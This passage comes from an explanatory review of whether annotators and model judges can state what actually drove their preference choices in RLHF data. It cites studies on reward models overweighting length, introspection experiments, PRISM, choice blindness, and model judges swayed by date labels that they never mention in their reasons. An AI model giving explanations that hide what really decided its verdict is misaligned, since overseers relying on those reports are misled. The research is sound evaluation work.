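| Helpfulness | 66.3% | 71.1% |
| Correctness | 69.4% | 72.6% |
| Coherence | 67.0% | 69.9% |
| Complexity | 89.1% | 91.1% |
| Verbosity | 79.1% | 82.2% |

Huo and colleagues conclude that reward models struggle to capture several dimensions at once, and report that those that do better on these tests tend to train better chatbots. But the classifier shows only that a model contains information about a dimension, not that the reward depends on it. For example, the classifier can easily predict verbosity from the ordinary chat model, which was never trained to produce a reward. The labels also limit the tests, because HelpSteer had one annotator per response and a single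 annotator's coherence rating is not very reliable.

A more direct test is to change one quality and see how the reward changes. Stiennon and colleagues swapped people's roles in summaries, so that whoever did something now had it done to them. Their larger reward model scored the original higher about 97% of the time, so it was clearly sensitive to this kind of factual error. They also had annotators improve summaries with small edits. When the edits made a summary longer, a separate group of people preferred the improved version about 89% of the time, and the reward model scored it higher about as often. When the edits made it shorter, people still preferred the improved version about three quarters of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only about two thirds of the time. The model had learned to reward length more than people did, even though its designers had restricted the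 human-written summaries to a narrow range of lengths to limit this effect.

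## Whether annotators can say which quality decided their choice

Developers can test what affects a reward model's score by editing a response, but asking annotators what decided their choice may not give a reliable answer. Psychologists have distrusted such explanations since at least 1977, when Nisbett and Wilson described people choosing among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason, as Wu recounts in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026).

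### Four things that can differ

Suppose an annotator picks the longer of two answers to a history question. All of the following may be true:

- She cares more about accuracy than about anything else in a chatbot (her stated priority).
- She says she picked this answer because it was accurate (her reason).
- She thought the answer was accurate (her perception).
- Over hundreds of her choices, length predicts what she picks better than accuracy does (the weight fitted to her choices).

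An annotator who says she chose the longer answer for its accuracy need not be lying, since the answer may have seemed more accurate to her because it was longer. Asking her which dimension decided her choice records the reason she gives, but a developer who wants to find choices based on presentation needs to know what her choices depend on.

To check whether people can say which qualities decided their choices, researchers fit weights for measured features to many judgments, ask people for their own weights, and calculate how closely the two sets match. A poor match may mean that people don't know what drives their choices, that they choose so inconsistently that the fitted weights are mostly noise, or that the researchers measured something other than what people mean by a word like "accurate".

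Language models allow a cleaner test, because researchers can train the weights into them. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained two models to make choices for 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each character had five random weights between −100 and 100, for attributes such as ceiling height, and chose the option with the higher total:

total = sum over the five attributes of (weight × value of the attribute on a common scale)

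The training data contained 50 choices per character but not the weights. The researchers then fitted weights to the models' new choices and separately asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. Each question came in a new conversation, so the models couldn't infer the answer from their earlier choices.

| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights with the true weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
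| Reported weights with the fitted weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on correct reports for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Reports by the original models with the fitted weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |

The reports contained real information, since the model couldn't have guessed random weights from common sense. But a model's reports don't always match its choices. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with the open model Qwen3-32B. Partway through training, the weights fitted to its choices correlated at 0.82 with the true weights, while its reports correlated at only 0.25 with the fitted weights. More training on choices alone raised these correlations to 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller models learned to choose well but never learned to report their weights accurately.

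Even an accurate report may not come from observing the decision. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that Plunkett and colleagues' models might have stored a fact about their preferences during training and then simply retrieved it. Atkinson and colleagues looked inside the network and estimated how much each part of the added training contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns were more alike in models that reported accurately (similarity 0.34) than in those that didn't (0.08). This suggests that accurate reports and choices draw on some of the same learned information, at least in this narrow task.

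These were choices between products with five listed attributes. Annotators don't see scores for a chatbot response's accuracy or clarity, so the researcher has to decide how to measure those qualities.

### What PRISM participants said and what they rewarded

Kirk and colleagues collected PRISM, a public dataset, in late 2023. Participants first rated how important it was that a chatbot be factual, safe, creative and so on. They then held up to seven conversations. In each one, up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. After each conversation, participants rated how well their top-rated answer did on seven attributes and how much each attribute had mattered in choosing it.

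Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed 29,347 of these responses, which came from 21 models and had ratings from 1,396 people. They calculated 12 features from the text of each response. Seven were meant to match the seven attributes, and the other five were features that PRISM's survey hadn't covered. They then fitted this model:

rating = level for the conversation + sum of (weight × feature) + effect of the model + effect of screen position

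Because of the first term, the analysis compares only answers to the same message from the same person. The model effect accounts for some chatbots being better overall than others. The table shows six of the 12 weights. Each weight is the change in rating when the feature increases by one standard deviation.

| Feature | Attribute it was meant to match | Rating points |
|---|---|---|
| Length | None | 5.56 |
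| Similarity to the user's message | Helpfulness | 3.69 |
| Lists and headings | None | 1.93 |
| Freedom from defects such as cut-off text | Fluency | 1.58 |
| Phrases expressing caution | Safety | 0.05 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | None | −2.14 |

Length had the largest weight, although nobody had asked participants about it. Participants' ratings within a conversation typically spanned 52 points, and all 12 features together raised the share of variation explained from 19.5% to only 25.6%, so length was not necessarily the main reason for most choices. The median response had 57 words, so participants may have preferred longer responses because they contained more information, rather than because of padding. In later turns, where participants compared two answers from the same model, the weight of length was only 1.84.

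Chen and colleagues then tested whether people reward what they say they value. If they do, someone who says creativity matters more than other attributes should give the measure of creativity more weight in their ratings. Across the seven attributes, the weight rose by an average of only 0.09 rating points for each standard deviation of stated importance, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.25.

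The result changed when they measured the attributes by averaging how factual, creative or safe other participants had found each of the 21 models' answers. People who put an attribute first did give higher ratings to models that others thought strong on it. When the analysis included both kinds of measure and combinations of text features chosen to predict perceptions, the average effect was 0.85 for other people's perceptions, 0.33 for the combinations and 0.00 for the original text measures.

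Participants' reasons also tended to match their perceptions. For example, when they rated an answer as highly factual, they usually also said factuality had mattered a lot in choosing it. After allowing for differences between participants and attributes, the standardised association between perceptions and reasons was 0.55. The association between reasons and the matching text measures was 0.03, and it fell to 0.01 once the analysis included perceptions. This is weaker evidence that participants knew why they chose an answer than it looks, because they gave their perceptions and reasons together, after the choice, in response to similarly worded statements. Someone who had just called an answer factual might well say that was why they chose it.

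The reasons participants gave were quite repeatable. When Chen and colleagues split each participant's conversations in half, the reasons in the two halves had correlations of 0.55 to 0.76, while the participant's fitted weights had an average correlation of only 0.02. The median participant had only six conversations, so even simulations with real, stable differences between people produced correlations almost as low. Repeatability alone would therefore favour the reasons over the fitted weights, but repeatable reasons can still be false.

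Participants' concrete requests were a better guide to how they weighed length than their general priorities were. Those who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, even when the analysis used only earlier conversations. The software that searched for these requests found only about a fifth of them, so the result is based on the most explicit ones.

None of this personal information helped much in predicting choices. A model with the same weights for everyone ranked 65.8% of held-out pairs correctly. Adding stated priorities produced no detectable improvement, and the largest gain from any personal information was 0.13 percentage points. A better model with no personal information gained 1.11 points.

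Stated preferences may also be hard to apply even when they are correct. In *EVALUESTEER* (2025), Ghate, Liu and colleagues gave model judges the full profile of an invented user, with about 200 statements of values and four of style. The best judges picked the response that suited the user less than 75% of the time, compared with over 99% when they saw only the relevant preferences. The 99% figure is inflated because the researchers had kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly when it saw only those preferences. Still, the profiles were accurate by design, so the judges' errors came from failing to apply them.

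### Rival explanations for the gap

Poor measurement probably explains much of the gap between stated priorities and ratings in PRISM. Chen and colleagues measured factuality by counting numbers and capitalised words, so a false date would raise the score. This count was almost unrelated to how factual people judged an answer to be (0.01), and even length was slightly more closely related (0.09). People may therefore have rewarded answers they considered factual without this showing up in the measure.

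Averaging could also make the measure based on other people's perceptions look better than it is. The measure combines many ratings, so random errors cancel out, and a model that people like overall tends to score well on every attribute. Across the 21 models, the attributes had an average correlation of 0.92. Chen and colleagues checked this by pairing each priority with the wrong attribute, which reduced the average effect from 0.93 to −0.06. After they removed general quality from the perceptions, an effect of 0.29 remained. General liking therefore can't explain the whole result, though it may explain much of its size.

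Priorities may also depend on the request. The weight of length was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics, which a single rating of what matters in general can't capture. Annotators may also have limited knowledge of what drives their choices, and this could be true alongside the other explanations. PRISM can't fully separate these explanations because nobody varied one quality while keeping the others constant.

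All of these explanations have much the same practical result when annotators are asked which quality decided their choice. The answer "accuracy" is fairly good evidence that the annotator found the response accurate, but developers who want to know whether length influenced the choice have to measure length themselves.

### When a confident tone passes for accuracy

PRISM doesn't show whether people's perceptions were correct, because nobody checked the facts in the responses. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowd workers check each response for ten types of error, including factual errors, and had a separate group rate its overall quality from 1 to 5. When they fitted weights for the error types to the overall ratings, refusing to answer lowered the ratings most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request had much smaller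 weights.

Some of that difference may come from noise. Annotators agreed more about refusals (Gwet's AC1 of 0.94) than about factual errors (0.64), and unreliable ratings shrink fitted weights. People may often miss factual errors but care a great deal about the ones they notice.

Hosking and colleagues then varied the tone of the responses by adding hidden instructions to answer either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Because this might also change the number of errors, the researchers checked 300 examples for each error type themselves. Overall, crowd workers missed factual errors that the researchers found, and they missed more of them in assertive responses. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, but the crowd workers reported more.

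The researchers weren't neutral judges of their own hypothesis, and cautious responses also tended to be shorter. But the experiment shows how an annotator's honest explanation can mislead a developer. An annotator who misses a false claim because it sounds confident will say that accuracy decided the choice, and the dataset will then record a choice influenced by tone as evidence that the chosen response was more accurate.

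Annotators' general impressions caused a similar problem. The researchers sometimes showed annotators a response that a model had written for a different request. These responses were irrelevant but no more likely to be false, yet annotators also marked them down for factual errors. This resembles a halo effect. An annotator who dislikes a response for one reason can also fault it for others.

### Explaining a choice nobody made

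Wu had 50 crowd workers each compare 20 pairs of chatbot responses. On four of the pairs, the page that asked them to justify their choice showed the response they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected. The workers noticed only 9% of these 200 swaps.

One participant had chosen an explanation of how Lucifer came to be linked with Venus, the morning star. The next page showed the other response, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the Moon and the Sun. The participant praised this other response as specific and accurate.

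| What the justification referred to | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 9.0% |
| Something in the response they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Something in the response they had rejected | 21.0% |
| Nothing specific in either | 35.5% |

Not all of the 91% who didn't object were inventing reasons. Over a third of the justifications still matched the original choice, and many others were vague, such as "Good response. I like it". In about a fifth of cases, though, people gave specific reasons for a choice they hadn't made. These proportions are approximate because language models did most of the sorting, with manual checks. Even a detailed and plausible reason may therefore have played no part in the choice.

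The page showed only one response. Annotation software often shows both, which would make swaps easier to spot. Participants also gave their reasons after choosing, and an annotator who only has to defend a decision can look for merits in whatever is on the screen.

Some model judges can be equally willing to defend a response they rejected. Wu told 15 models that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine almost always objected when their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When only the earlier verdict remained, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7% of the false statements, up from 1.5%, but six models still caught nearly all of them.

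### Whether model judges report what changed their verdict

With a model judge, researchers can run the same comparison twice and change one irrelevant detail. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) did this with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judges compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories, and gave a brief reason for each verdict. The researchers added a sentence to each text claiming, for instance, that it was written in 1950 or 2025, then swapped these labels.

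On the factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labelled with the newer date and 42% when it was labelled with the older one. The wording of the answers was the same in both cases, so the label accounts for the 30-point difference. Neither judge mentioned a label in any of its reasons; they cited clarity, fluency or completeness.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a larger study with six judges, found some exceptions. The table uses its results for the date labels. "Shift" is the difference, in percentage points, in how often the judge chose the first text, and "mentioned" is the share of reasons that referred to the date.

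| Judge | Factual answers: shift | Mentioned | Stories: shift | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

Claude 3 Haiku had the largest shift on stories, 71 points, and never mentioned the date. Gemma and Qwen often mentioned it for factual answers, where a recent date could reasonably matter, but mentioning it didn't make their verdicts steadier. They almost never mentioned it for stories, though the date still changed many verdicts.

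Both studies asked for a short explanation of why one text was better, which invites comments on its content. The date label might also have worked indirectly, by making the newer text seem clearer, in which case the stated reason would be true but incomplete. PRISM raised the same problem with length. A developer reading only the reasons would still not know that dates affected the result. These judges are well behind current models, so the size of the effect needs retesting, but the test is easy to repeat.

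Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether a different procedure makes judges harder to sway. They had five small open models compare summaries in three ways. In the first, the direct version, the judge gave a verdict and a brief explanation. In the second, it considered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In the third, it wrote notes on these four criteria, quoting a passage for each note. It then scored the summaries using only the notes, which it couldn't change, and added up the scores.

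| | Direct verdict | Criteria first | Quoted evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations that echoed irrelevant padding as a merit | 30–55% | 48–70% | 15–26% |
| Verdicts changed after the judge learned that labels were false | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Equivalent summaries called a tie | About 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |

Naming the criteria first made the judges more likely to describe padding as a strength, perhaps because a long summary is easy to call "complete". Quoting evidence helped much more, but some of that gain may come from ties. Adding up whole-number scores makes ties likely, and a judge that rates nearly everything equal has few verdicts that a label could change. The study also reports no confidence intervals.

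Another approach infers what drove a choice from the judgments themselves rather than from stated reasons. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 model judges which of two responses was better overall and, separately, which had more of each of 87 attributes. When two judges picked different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the usable attribute comparisons. The attribute weights that best predicted each judge's verdicts differed between judges but were very stable for any one judge. Seven people who judged 23 pairs showed a similar pattern, with 92% agreement on attributes and 62% on the winner.

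Agreement on factual accuracy was weaker than the averages suggest. Among models that chose different winners, it was only 64%, compared with 92% on harmfulness. The main figure also excludes comparisons where a judge changed its answer when the responses swapped places. Still, the results suggest that disagreement over a winner often comes from different priorities, which developers can estimate without asking anyone to introspect. The method requires many choices from each judge, so it can't identify the reason for a single choice.

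### Wording the question for one pair of responses

Suppose a user asks for the highest mountain in Africa and how long it takes to climb. The annotator compares these responses:

> **Response A.** Africa's highest mountain is Kilimanjaro, in Kenya. Most routes take five to nine days, and a slower climb gives your body more time to adjust to the altitude.

> **Response B.** Kilimanjaro, in Tanzania. The climb takes about a week.

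Kilimanjaro is in Tanzania, so A has a factual error, but it is also more informative. Three hypothetical annotators choose B:

| Annotator | Noticed the wrong country | Prefers short answers | What would have led them to choose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | Yes | No | Correcting the country |
| Erik | No | Yes | Making A as short as B |
| Farah | Yes | Yes | Only both changes together |

The simplest wording is a single forced choice: "Which quality decided your choice: accuracy, completeness, clarity or length?" Dina can answer "accuracy", and Erik can answer "length" if he knows himself well enough. Farah has no correct answer, since neither quality alone was decisive. Translation research supports keeping the list short, because annotators agree better on broad categories than on detailed ones. It also shows a drawback of forcing a single answer, since when Stymne and Ahrenberg disagreed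 about whether an error affected adequacy or fluency, one of them had usually answered "both". But they were classifying a visible error, not explaining a choice. None of the studies described here tests whether chatbot annotators, when required to name one deciding quality, pick the one that would have changed their choice.

Developers could instead ask annotators for several reasons with weights, for example by having them divide 100 points among the qualities. Farah might give 50 to accuracy and 50 to length. The regressions on NIST's 2006 summaries support the idea that several qualities contribute to an overall judgment and that assessors weigh them differently. But those weights were estimated from the ratings, not reported by the assessors. Translation annotators also agree less on how serious an error is than on its broad category, so the points will probably be noisier than the list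 of reasons.

PRISM comes closest to testing this wording in chat. Its participants rated each of seven reasons separately, and the averages ran from 62 to 83 out of 100, so most people rated nearly every reason as important. Asking them to divide a fixed number of points among the reasons would force them to choose, but PRISM didn't test that. Its list also omitted length, so Erik would have had to express his preference as something else, such as helpfulness.

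A "no single reason" option would suit Farah. The frequent answer of "both" in Stymne and Ahrenberg's study supports offering it, and Tapwal and colleagues' results with summaries give it limited support. Their judges could always declare a tie, but almost never did until the procedure made them compare the summaries criterion by criterion. Adding an option therefore doesn't ensure that annotators will use it when they should. People may also overuse it to save time. PRISM's "not applicable" option, which participants used for up to 21% of ratings on some attributes, differs because it applies to one quality and not to the choice as a whole. Developers would need to separate "several qualities mattered" from "I don't know", and no one has tested how chatbot annotators would use either.

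The last wording has annotators mark passages before they choose: "Highlight anything that counts for or against each response. Then choose one, and name the quality that decided it." Dina and Farah would highlight "Kenya", which a reviewer could check. Erik might notice the error while looking for something to mark, and change his reason or even his choice. In Song and colleagues' translation study, marking errors in both translations raised agreement about which was better for German, but hardly at all for Chinese. Tapwal and colleagues' results with evidence-first judges suggest a similar benefit for summaries.

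However, annotators can't highlight a passage to mark a response's length or a confident tone that runs throughout it, and these are the influences that PRISM and Hosking and colleagues give most reason to worry about. A highlighted "Kenya" proves that Farah saw the error, but not that it decided her choice. The translation and summarization results also don't show whether marking makes the stated reason more faithful, since they measured agreement on the winner and resistance to irrelevant cues.

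Developers can check any of these wordings by editing the responses. Suppose 100 annotators see the original pair, 60 choose B, and 45 of those name accuracy as the deciding quality. Another 100 similar annotators see the same pair with "Kenya" corrected to "Tanzania" in A, and 35 choose B. Ignoring chance differences between the groups, and assuming the correction made nobody switch to B, it changed 25 choices, so at least 20 of the 45 who named accuracy would have chosen B anyway. Some of those 20 may resemble Farah, who saw the error and cared about it but had another sufficient reason. Others may have explained a preference for short answers as a concern for accuracy. Showing a third group a version of A that is both corrected and shortened would help to show how much length contributed.
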